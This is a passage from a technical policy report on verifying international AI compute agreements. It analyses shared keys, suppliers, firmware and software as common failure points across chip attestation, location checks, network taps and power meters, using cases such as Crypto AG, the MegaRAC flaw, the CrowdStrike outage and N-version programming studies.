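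*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) traces that signature to the keys in Nvidia's Confidential Computing system, which Nvidia did not design to withstand advanced physical attacks. An extracted key would defeat both the work report and the location report, as in the example of two checks and one key.

Nvidia's tracking service, Fleet Intelligence, shows how much can depend on one company. An agent, a small program on the customer's servers, sends information about each GPU to Nvidia's cloud. For the integrity check, Nvidia explains, the chip signs its measurements with certificates that lead back to Nvidia's root of trust. Nvidia's attestation service then compares them with Nvidia's reference values and returns a pass or fail, daily or on demand. Nvidia estimates location from information reported by the GPU and from network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's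 *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

When an auditor gets an identity result and a location from this service, both come through one agent, one cloud service and one vendor. The service supports Hopper chips but offers attestation only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The H200 is a Hopper chip, and Eastland describes it as the most advanced that US rules have allowed Nvidia to ship to China. For an H200, the auditor would need other proof of which chip a location refers to. Even for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's description of the service does not explain how it ties a location to an attested chip.

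### US legislation on chip location

As of December 4, 2026, the Chip Security Act had not passed, though a House committee had approved its version by 42 votes to 0 on March 26 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding chip security provisions to the annual defence bill. His amendment would first require the Commerce Department to assess which mechanisms could reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted or accessed a chip (Huizenga, 2026).

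By November the Senate's defence bill also contained the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved its inclusion in the final package. Eastland reports that his was the last approval needed. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. As Eastland describes the Act, the security mechanism for exported chips would either track their location or monitor inventory.

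Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. On November 30, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use the Fleet Intelligence service, so that customers can verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. The service covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

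If the Act passes and the Commerce Department accepts a vendor's own service, the vendor will control the chip's identity, the reference values and the location report. That may be tolerable for export enforcement, where the vendor is subject to US law and the customer is the suspect. A rival government checking American data centres under an AI agreement would have much less reason to accept that arrangement.

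### Identifying a chip without its key

Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a physical fingerprint. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same model. In their test, parts of the GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. Before sale, someone runs the test on each chip and records the results. Later, the verifier has the chip repeat the test and compares the new results with the recorded ones.

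A fixed fingerprint would be easy to copy after the first check, so the verifier uses a new seed for each test. The seed is a number that changes how the race unfolds, and the chip must produce the matching fingerprint.

The researchers ran the test 10 times with each of two seeds on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of each set of 10 runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100% (98.5% to 100%). In a separate check on eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

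These results are encouraging but fall well short of a working location check. Choosing among 24 chips is much easier than choosing among the thousands in a large cluster. Every chip tested was also already on record, so the method only had to pick the closest match. The test did not measure how often the method would reject a device imitating a recorded chip, which is the case that matters when a prover is cheating.

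Timing is also difficult because one run takes about 2.9 seconds. A prover who made the test 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for the signal to reach a chip about 2,900 kilometres farther away and return. The verifier could time a separate, quick reply instead, but would then need another way to show that the reply came from the fingerprinted chip. Tee and Happel recognise that a faster version of the test would undermine the method. They also say researchers still need to establish whether a fast simulation could imitate a chip, and whether fingerprints stay stable over a chip's life, after transport and at different temperatures.

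Building the record takes about 12 hours of testing per chip before sale if the verifier records eight runs for each seed and uses a new seed every day for five years. Weekly checks would cut this to less than two hours. Tee and Happel suggest developing several different tests, so that a prover that defeated one would still face others it had not seen.

A working fingerprint would replace the on-chip key with the record of fingerprints in the location check's column of the dependency table. If the chip vendor makes and keeps that record, attestation and location both still depend on the vendor, although a key stolen from one chip would no longer defeat both. If the verifier makes its own record when inspectors first see the chips, the two checks are more independent, but the inspectors would have to confirm that no one had swapped the chips before they arrived.

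### What to ask about each key

For each key, the verifier should find out who issues it, what it signs and which measures stop if someone withdraws it. The table below gives the answers for the invented installation, with a CPU key added because GPU attestation depends on one. It lists supplier keys for the taps and meters, though the verifier could issue those keys instead.

| Key | Issuer | What it signs | What stops if the issuer withdraws it |
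|---|---|---|---|
| Identity key of one chip | Chip vendor | Work reports and location replies | Attestation and location check for that chip |
| Key that certifies chips | Chip vendor | Certificates for many chips | Attestation and location checks for all of them |
| Reference-file key | Chip vendor | Lists of approved software | Attestation on every chip using those files |
| CPU attestation key | CPU vendor | Reports on the protected virtual machine | Joint CPU and GPU attestation on that server |
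| Tap key | Tap supplier | Traffic fingerprints | Network tap |
| Meter key | Meter supplier | Current recordings | Power metering |

The issuer column should show who generates each key as well as the supplier's name. If one contractor generates the tap and meter keys for both suppliers, those two rows should be grouped. The verifier should also check whether any key is used for more than one purpose. Separate keys for work reports and location replies would help if the prover could steal one without the other, but not if both are stored in the same part of the chip under the same protection.

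The verifier also needs to know what ties the CPU's evidence to the GPU's. Intel's joint check puts both results in one signed document, but Intel's description allows the GPU to be in a remote server. A shared document, or the same random number in both reports, can show that the reports belong to one request, but not that the chips are in one machine. A GPU signature that covers the CPU's identity would be stronger evidence, as would inspectors' records of which GPUs are installed in which server. A supplier that claims to bind the two should be able to demonstrate that its service rejects a valid CPU report from one machine when it is paired with a valid GPU report from another.

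If the verifier learns that the key certifying the chips has leaked and the vendor revokes it, attestation and location checks stop for every affected chip, possibly at many sites. If the vendor does not revoke it, both checks keep producing results that no one should trust. The vendor may hesitate because revocation would disrupt its paying customers, and its home government may have an interest in the decision. An agreement should therefore let the verifier stop accepting a key without waiting for the vendor.

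A prover might even welcome a revocation, since it removes two measures without any visible tampering at the site. The agreement should treat the affected chips as unverified from then on and specify a response, such as an inspection within a fixed number of days and closer review of the power and tap records. These fallback checks must work without the revoked key. If inspectors identify chips by their signatures, or the power meter's reference recording relies on attestation, the revocation would immediately weaken those checks too.

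## Check the suppliers

Devices with separate keys are still not independent if the same company made their chips. In the invented installation, the AI chips, taps, power meters and data gateway are from four different brands. The verifier can tell from the brands who sold each device, but not who designed or manufactured its chips or whose circuits those chips contain.

### What lies behind a brand name

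SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, lists the companies that may work on a single chip. Design teams in several countries use software from one set of companies and ready-made circuits from another. Mask shops turn the layout into stencils for printing it, a foundry makes the chip, and other companies package, test and distribute it. No single company can see the whole chain, so an honest tap supplier may not know where every part of its tap came from.

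Most chip companies design chips and leave the manufacturing to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for others. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that these companies depend on offshore foundries, especially for the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes the leading AI chips of both Nvidia and AMD. Requiring a mix of the two brands helps a verifier if one company has made a design mistake, but a fault that arises at the foundry could affect both brands.

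Changing foundries doesn't remove every overlap either, because chip designers license many of their circuits from other companies. A modern multifunction chip can contain hundreds of these licensed blocks, from simple controllers to units that handle encryption, and two rival companies can put the same block into chips made at different foundries. A flaw in a shared block that generates keys could undermine every signature those chips make, while a flaw in one that runs a display probably matters much less.

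Other shared parts are easy to overlook:

- **Design software** turns a written description of a chip into gates and wires. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of it, so a fault in one product could reach the chips of many designers.
- **Server-management chips** let an operator control a server remotely, even when its main processor is off. Servers of different brands often have the same company's chip, and the data gateway and the verifier's own analysis machines are servers too.
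- **Optical transceivers** convert electrical signals to light and back at the ends of a fibre. The taps and the gateway may use the same model.

In a concentrated market, device makers are likely to share suppliers even if nobody intends it. Suppose one foundry makes 60% of the chips suitable for taps, meters and gateways, and two others make 20% each. If three device makers choose independently in proportion to those shares, the chance that they all use different foundries is only 14%. Industry-wide market shares are a rough guide at best, because the verifier needs to know how many companies can make the particular part, and for the most advanced chips there may be only one.

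Concentrated manufacturing also helps verification, since chips are easier to count when few factories make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the development times of its highest-priority mechanisms with the limited time before manufacturing becomes less concentrated. More foundries would give the verifier more independent sources for its own devices, but would also make the prover's undeclared clusters harder to find.

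### Crypto AG

Governments have relied on a shared supplier before without knowing who controlled it. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, including the nuclear rivals India and Pakistan. In 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained internal histories from the CIA and the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. The Post's account, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, describes how the two agencies came to own the company.

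In 1951 Boris Hagelin, the founder of Crypto AG, made a handshake agreement to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. In 1967 the company released an electronic model whose inner workings the US National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. Three years later, the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, agreed to buy the company for about $5.75 million, and a law firm in Liechtenstein hid the buyers' identities. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

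From then on, Crypto AG made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else. At times, including in the 1980s, its machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The BND left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018.

Employees, customers and the Swiss federal police might have exposed this but did not. Hundreds of employees sold or serviced the machines without knowing about the weakness. The machines' output looked random, and customers who compared two of their own machines would have found them identical. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992, and the publicity led the Swiss federal police to investigate, but they could not establish who owned the company.

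Swiss foreign intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign intelligence services owned Crypto AG, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services. The service kept this from the political leadership and used what it learned about the company's weak encryption machines to read foreign messages. Switzerland's national police could not find out who owned the company, so a verifier should not put much weight on a search of company registers.

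Buying from a competitor might not have helped. In November 2020, the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that Omnisec, another Swiss manufacturer, had ties to US intelligence and had also sold manipulated devices (Swissinfo, *Second Swiss firm allegedly sold encrypted spying devices*). If that is right, a government that split its orders between the two companies had two suppliers tied to the same intelligence services. The practice may have been more widespread. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates parts of the committee's findings, mentions a 2007 fact sheet stating that many manufacturers had built weaknesses into devices for some customers, and that US intelligence agencies and some of their allies were behind this.

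The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected, correctly but without proof, that it had Western ties. A verifier can also be cautious about where a supplier is based and whom it works with, without having to show that anything is wrong with the product.

GPDel concluded that Swiss agencies could examine their own Crypto machines, and even influence the design, only because the company developed and built them in Switzerland. It believes the company never sold weak devices to those agencies. But buyers still have to inspect what a domestic supplier sells them. Omnisec was also Swiss, and according to SecurityWeek its faulty devices went to several federal agencies, including the intelligence services, and to the bank UBS.

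### One government, several suppliers

A government that can give a company orders does not need to buy it secretly. The Chip Security Act would be an open order of roughly this kind, covering exported US AI chips of every brand. A secret order could reach the same companies. Two suppliers in one country therefore share an element, the government that can give them orders, even if they compete and have no parts in common.

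In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that rival states will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". Cankaya therefore asks for "no single chain of trust", with network taps built from several simple devices from different supply chains.

If the suppliers of the taps and the meters are both in the prover's country, the prover may be able to weaken the devices before they reach the site. If both suppliers are in the verifier's country, the prover has reason to fear that the devices will leak its models and data. An agreement between rivals has to address both concerns, and one side may reject a supplier because the other side accepts it.

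### What inspecting silicon can show

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys the ways to check a chip from design through manufacture and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends combining several and putting the most effort into the chips whose compromise would do the most damage.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* highlights three of the threats in that survey. A licensed block may be malicious. Someone may alter the impurities that control how individual transistors behave, which can be done without changing the visible wiring. Someone may also replace the silicon inside the package. No software update can repair any of these after installation.

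An inspector also needs something to compare the chip with. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from Flashbots, a research group that works on blockchain systems, treats this as a separate problem from the inspection. It also raises the problem of why a user who did not inspect the chip should believe the person who did. Even if the inspector has the original design files, checking that a scan of the chip matches them is still an open research challenge, according to Baker and colleagues.

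The comparison the laboratory makes determines what it can find:

| Comparison | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One unit with others of the same model | A unit that someone altered or swapped | A flaw in every copy |
| A unit with the approved design | A change made to every copy during manufacture | A flaw in the design; changes too small for the scan |
| The design with what it is supposed to do | A weakness from the designer or a licensed block | A weakness that the reviewers do not recognise |

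Crypto AG's machines would have passed the first two comparisons, because the company built them exactly as designed. But a government could have seen that its machine was different by comparing it with one sold to a friend of the United States. Verifiers can make a similar comparison by buying some units anonymously through ordinary shops and distributors and checking them against the ones the supplier delivered for the agreement. This catches a version made specially for the verifier, but not a weakness in every unit the supplier sells.

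Cankaya goes further and classifies any chip that the relying party's own country did not make and assemble as "always untrusted, even if inspected". Few countries could make an advanced chip under this rule, so most verifiers would have to use simpler ones.

### Thirty years of warhead detectors

People working on nuclear arms control have long tried to build electronics that two hostile sides can both trust. Before a country dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors want to confirm from its radiation that it is real, but the measurement would reveal design secrets. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement and shows only a pass or a fail. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that it has no hidden switch that lets the host produce a pass. In Princeton Engineering (2019), Alexander Glaser of Princeton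 University explains that a host who builds the machine and controls its surroundings "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that almost thirty years of work had produced no viable and widely accepted system for such measurements. Researchers had built several prototypes but struggled to show that they contained no hidden switches or side channels (unintended paths for information to escape). This doesn't prove that it can't be done. But these devices did one simple job, and the two sides had strong reasons to agree, so a verifier should be sceptical of any supplier who certifies that a far more complex chip is clean.

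Kütt and Glaser's answer was to build a detector around the 6502, a 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in modern processors. Hobbyists have reconstructed its complete circuit from photographs, so inspectors can check a chip against that reference. Also, nobody in the 1970s could have rigged the chip to defeat a detector that did not yet exist. In tests with 150 measurements of each object, the detector clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added. Each measurement takes two to three minutes.

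A chip this slow could not fingerprint the traffic of a data centre, where a single fast link can carry millions of packets per second. It might suit simpler jobs, such as checking a seal or comparing a few readings from a power meter. The argument from age also applies to other hardware, so a verifier could build some of its devices from ordinary parts made before anyone proposed the agreement, if it can confirm when they were made.

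Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser (2021), by contrast, argue in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* that a common platform that many people test intensively would be easier to authenticate than the unique hardware and software of most earlier inspection systems. For AI verification, that would mean using the same trusted device in several measures.

Whether to use one tested platform instead of two different devices depends on how much the testing achieves. Suppose each of the two devices has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the prover can use. If the flaws are unrelated, there is a 1% chance that both devices have one, so the single platform does better only if testing brings its chance of a usable flaw below 1%. That may be realistic for something as simple as the 6502 detector, but it is hard to believe for a modern server, given the record of the information barriers. If the two devices share a foundry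 or a licensed block, however, the chance that both are flawed may be higher than 1%, and the common platform may give up less independence than it seems to.

### A procedure for the verifier

This check covers two tiers of suppliers for each critical part, meaning any part whose fault could make a measure report a false pass. The first tier is the company that designed the part, and the second is the foundry that made it and the companies that licensed blocks for it. The table below lists both tiers for four parts of the invented installation. The companies and countries are also invented.

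| Part | Designer | Foundry | Source of the signing block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | Chip vendor (country A) | F (country C) | L (country A) |
| Processor in the taps | P (country B) | F (country C) | L (country A) |
| Signing chip in the power meters | Q (country B) | G (country B) | L (country A) |
| Management chip in the data gateway | R (country C) | F (country C) | Unknown |

The four parts have four different designers, but three of them contain company L's block. The fourth might too, since its entry is unknown, so it counts as shared. A prover secretly training on declared chips previously had to compromise two elements to defeat all three measures (attestation, the taps and the power meters). In the worst case, a flaw in L's block is now enough. Foundry F could also reach all three, because it made both the AI chip and the management chip in the gateway, which carries the data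 from the taps and meters.

The worst case may be unlikely. A foundry that altered chips for a client would risk its whole business, and many of its staff might notice. It would also have to alter them long before they were installed, perhaps without knowing where they would go. The verifier should still add F and L to the dependency table and then decide which to replace first.

**Jurisdiction.** For each company, the verifier records where it is registered, where it does the work and who owns it, as far as anyone can tell. The verifier gives each government its own row in the dependency table. In the example, country A has authority over L and country C over F, so either government might be able to affect all three measures. If one of them is the prover, replacing the supplier under its authority should come first.

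**Random selection of units.** The supplier delivers more units than the verifier needs, and the verifier records every serial number before anyone knows which units will go where. The prover and verifier then draw lots by a method that neither can bias alone. This matters most for a device such as the gateway, where the site needs only one, because inspecting a hundred other units gives no protection if the supplier or prover chooses the one that is installed.

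A verifier can send some units to a laboratory, but the most thorough inspections destroy the chip, so they provide evidence only about the rest of the batch. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a post on Flashbots' forum, suggests registering some deliberately altered chips along with the genuine ones. If the laboratory doesn't know which chips were altered, the verifier can measure how often it detects them before trusting a clean result. The post also warns that a dishonest inspector could claim to have found tampering and leave only a half-destroyed chip as evidence. To guard against this, two laboratories, one from each side, could photograph every stage together.

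The verifier should store extra units from each batch under the seals of both parties, along with any design files and delivery records the supplier is willing to release. Inspection methods improve, and a flaw may come to light years after installation. With a sealed sample, the verifier can check whether its own batch has the flaw without taking a working device out of service, and can compare a suspicious unit with one that the prover has never had in its building. The agreement should specify which verification measure will replace this one if a stored sample turns out to be bad, because every unit from that batch may have to be removed at once.

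## Check the shared firmware and software

Switching suppliers does little good if the new device runs the same code. Copying software costs almost nothing, so companies that compete on hardware often license the same firmware or download the same free libraries.

### Where the common code sits

Code that several verification measures might share sits in at least six places in and around an AI data centre:

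- **Management firmware** runs on the server-management chips, also called baseboard management controllers. It works beneath the operating system, so security software on the server cannot detect or block what happens there, as TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* explains.
- **Boot firmware** starts the main processor and decides which operating system may load. The shared key in PKfail belonged to this layer.
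- **GPU firmware and drivers** come from the chip vendor. Attestation can confirm that a chip runs the approved version, but if that version has a flaw, every chip that passes has it too.
- **Cryptographic libraries** generate keys and make and check signatures. The ROCA flaw was in such a library.
- **Update channels** deliver new code to many devices, often within hours and without anyone at the site approving it.
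- **The verifier's analysis software** turns recordings into verdicts. It is easy to leave off the list because the prover never touches it, but a mistake in one program that reads both the tap data and the power data can hide a violation from both measures.

### One management firmware in many brands of server

AMI, the company whose test key caused PKfail, also sells MegaRAC, firmware for management controllers. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC that let an attacker take full control of a server without a valid login. In an advisory, the UAE Cyber Security Council lists ASUS, Lenovo, HPE and ASRock among the affected makers and gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The machines confirmed to be affected include HPE's Cray XD670, a server for AI work. According to Daily Security Review's *Critical MegaRAC Bug Lets Attackers Hijack and Brick Servers*,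 an attacker could install malware, alter firmware or damage the hardware.

A different version number would not have given much protection, because MITRE's official record, *CVE-2024-54085* (2025), lists releases in both the 12 and 13 series as affected. Eclypsium found the flaw while studying AMI's fix for an earlier login bypass, disclosed in 2023, so a supplier that had recently installed a fix could still have had this flaw.

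Eclypsium found roughly 1,000 exposed systems on the public internet and, in *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, expected more manufacturers to be affected than it had confirmed. Internet exposure is a sensible measure of the danger for an ordinary company but a much weaker one in verification, because the prover runs the building's internal network and may be able to reach management controllers that have never been connected to the internet.

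Fixes also reach operators slowly because they have to pass from AMI to each server maker first. On June 25, 2025, more than three months after the disclosure, the US government listed the flaw as one that attackers were exploiting. It set a deadline of July 16 to fix the flaw or stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*.

In the invented installation, attestation should still work despite a flaw like this, because the AI chips sign their own reports and those reports should show any change to the approved software. The data gateway has no such protection unless its supplier added it, and the taps and power meters send their data through it. If the tap supplier also built its taps around an ordinary server, the same flaw might affect the taps directly.

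### One faulty update on millions of computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon security program watches computers for signs of attack. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration file that made Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly. The file was live for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft counted about 8.5 million crashed devices. The crashes affected under 1% of all Windows machines but disrupted hospitals and airlines, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports.

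This was an accident. CrowdStrike had relied on tests it ran in March when it released the file. The Hacker News (2024) traces the crash to a validation problem, chiefly a mismatch in the number of inputs that different parts of the software handled. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again ten days later.

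The hospitals and airlines had different staff, buildings and networks, but they shared an update channel for Falcon, which many of them had bought to make their systems safer. Linux and macOS computers kept working because they do not use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. Running two operating systems would have kept part of an organisation's equipment working.

A verifier may also want security software on the taps, the gateway and the analysis computer. If it uses the same product on all of them, one bad update can stop the taps and the power meters at the same time. The verifier could normally count missing data as a failed check, but this would be hard to do if an update cut off data from every site under an agreement, including the compliant ones. A ten-day excused outage would not hide a training run that lasts for months, but it might be long enough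 to move chips to an undeclared building.

### Separately written programs

One remedy is to have different people write the software for each measure. Computer scientists have studied this since 1978 under the name N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Much of the promised benefit depends on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently.

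Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for part of a simulated anti-missile system. The program had to check radar readings against 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each student received 15 worked examples. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers drew a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them.

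All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to the calculation in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual total was about 100 standard deviations higher. At least four programs failed on 361 of those 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of them.

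The students' shared training does not seem to explain the common faults, because all of those in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others. Some of the mistakes were ordinary. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did too. About half of all faults appeared in two or more programs.

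Voting still reduced failures, from an average of about 700 inputs in a million for a single program to about 40 for a group of three that took the majority's answer. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the groups would have failed on about one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a buyer cannot infer much about a particular group from the average gain.

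### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, objected strongly, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the experiment had tested classroom programmers following a "casual programming process", and that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. They considered 200 acceptance tests far too few and the program, with its six-page specification, too small. They also pointed to their own study, in which programmers wrote six versions of a flight-control program. Among the 82 faults found before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

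Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results. Counting identical faults, they wrote, does not show whether programs fail on the same inputs. Many of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in completely different parts of the code. The UCLA study had used only 1,000 test inputs and published no failure rates, and they could find no sign that it had tested independence.

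They also answered the complaints about method. The students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, which only determined whether a program entered the experiment. Both programs were tiny by industrial standards. The UCLA specification was longer, at 64 pages, partly because it prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. In a separate NASA project, four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's, and a team that included Kelly found that these programs did not fail independently either.

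The reply is convincing on whether the programs failed independently. Joseph made another objection that could matter to a verifier. Knight and Leveson counted a group as failed whenever most of its members were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed, and differing answers would at least show that something was wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that cannot produce an answer has also failed. Verifiers mostly can't rely on differing answers as a warning anyway, because two analysis programs that both miss a violation give the same answer, "nothing to report".

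The experiment still concerned one small program written by students, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI models now write much new software, which makes it easy to produce separate versions. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents, using 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

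Most of the shared failures came from two conditions that depend on the smallest circle around three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. Among 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

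Ron and colleagues still consider voting worthwhile, since average failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. That drop overstates the benefit of voting, because one program failed 10,469 times and the other two programs in any group could usually outvote it. Without that program, the average for a single program is about 173. Nearly a third of the groups still failed on some inputs.

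A broader study suggests which differences are worth paying for. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve AI models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages. They measured how much of the improvement that independence would have allowed a majority vote actually achieved:

| Group of three programs | Share of the possible gain |
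|---|---|
| All from the same AI model | 27% |
| From at least two models | 44% |
| All in the same language | 37% |
| In at least two languages | 44% |
| All from the same style of instruction | 41% |
| From at least two styles of instruction | 44% |

Using five programs instead of three hardly changed the overall figure, and the best pair of models did not beat the best single model. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest sizes a problem allowed. The twelve models in the study are well behind the best of late 2026. Newer models will make fewer mistakes, but the stronger models in the study still tended to repeat their own mistakes. If the tap supplier and the meter supplier used the same AI model to write their firmware, the verifier should list that model as a shared element.

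### Why careful separation is not enough

A mathematical explanation for all this appeared a year before the Knight and Leveson paper. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, start from all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. A hard input has a high θ and an easy one has a θ near zero. The argument then takes three steps:

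1. Choose one program and one input at random. The program fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ(x) over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs.
2. Choose two programs independently and give both the same input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)².
3. Average over the inputs. Two programs fail together with probability E[θ²], which equals (E[θ])² plus the variance of θ.

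Multiplying the two failure rates gives only (E[θ])². The true figure is larger by the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard. Otherwise, the two programs will fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, even if the teams that wrote them worked in complete isolation, as the model assumes.

Suppose that 1% of inputs each defeat half of all possible programs and the rest defeat none. A single program then fails on 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of inputs, or one in 200. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.005² = 0.000025 of inputs, or one in 40,000. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, or one in 400, which is 100 times as often. This is because any input that defeats one program must be among the hard 1%, and the other program fails on half of those.

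Majority voting doesn't help in this example. On a hard input, three programs that are each wrong half the time produce a wrong majority half the time, so the group fails on 0.5% of inputs, the same as one program. If each program were wrong on 60% of hard inputs, the majority would be wrong slightly more often than a single program. A verifier that raises an alarm whenever any program does is more reliable at catching problems, because it misses one only when every program does. Even then, five programs would all miss on about one input in 3,200, compared with about one in 320 billion if their failures were independent.

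The model averages over inputs that arrive by chance, but a cheating prover can choose the input. In the example, a prover who knows which workloads are hard will use only those, and two analysis programs will then both miss the violation with probability 0.25. The figure of 0.0025 applies only when the workload arrives by chance.

Measuring the joint failure rate directly takes many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a tester must see about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one in a thousand. Confirming the figure of 0.000025 in the same way would take about 184,000. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for life-critical software, which has far stricter requirements.

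### Choosing methods that find different things hard

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods, such as different languages, tools or ways of testing. Each method has its own measure of difficulty, θA(x) for method A and θB(x) for method B. The chance that a program from each method fails on the same input is then E[θA] × E[θB] plus the covariance of θA and θB. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

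The same numbers illustrate the effect of overlap. Each program below fails on 0.5% of inputs, because 1% of inputs are hard for its method and half of that method's programs fail on each hard input.

| How the two programs relate | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| Identical code | 0.005 |
| Written separately by the same method | 0.0025 |
| Different methods that share half of their hard inputs | 0.00125 |
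| Failures independent | 0.000025 |
| Different methods with no hard inputs in common | 0 |

To match independence, the two methods could share only 1% of their hard inputs. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data, and a negative one only in a separate, rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors.

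Even so, two equally reliable methods that differ somewhat should do better than one method used twice. If the second method is much less reliable, it can cancel the benefit, because its programs may fail on inputs that are hard for the first method as well as on inputs that are hard for the second.

The benefit of mixing methods also depends on how many alarms the verifier requires before acting. For systems that fail only if every version fails, Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, the versions should be spread as evenly as possible over the available methods. Five versions built with three methods should be split 2-2-1 rather than 3-1-1. The proof does not carry over to a vote in which two of three versions must agree, and for some combinations of methods, a mixed group is worse than three versions from one method. A verifier who requires two alarms before acting,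 perhaps to avoid wrongly accusing a rival government, cannot assume that mixing methods will help.

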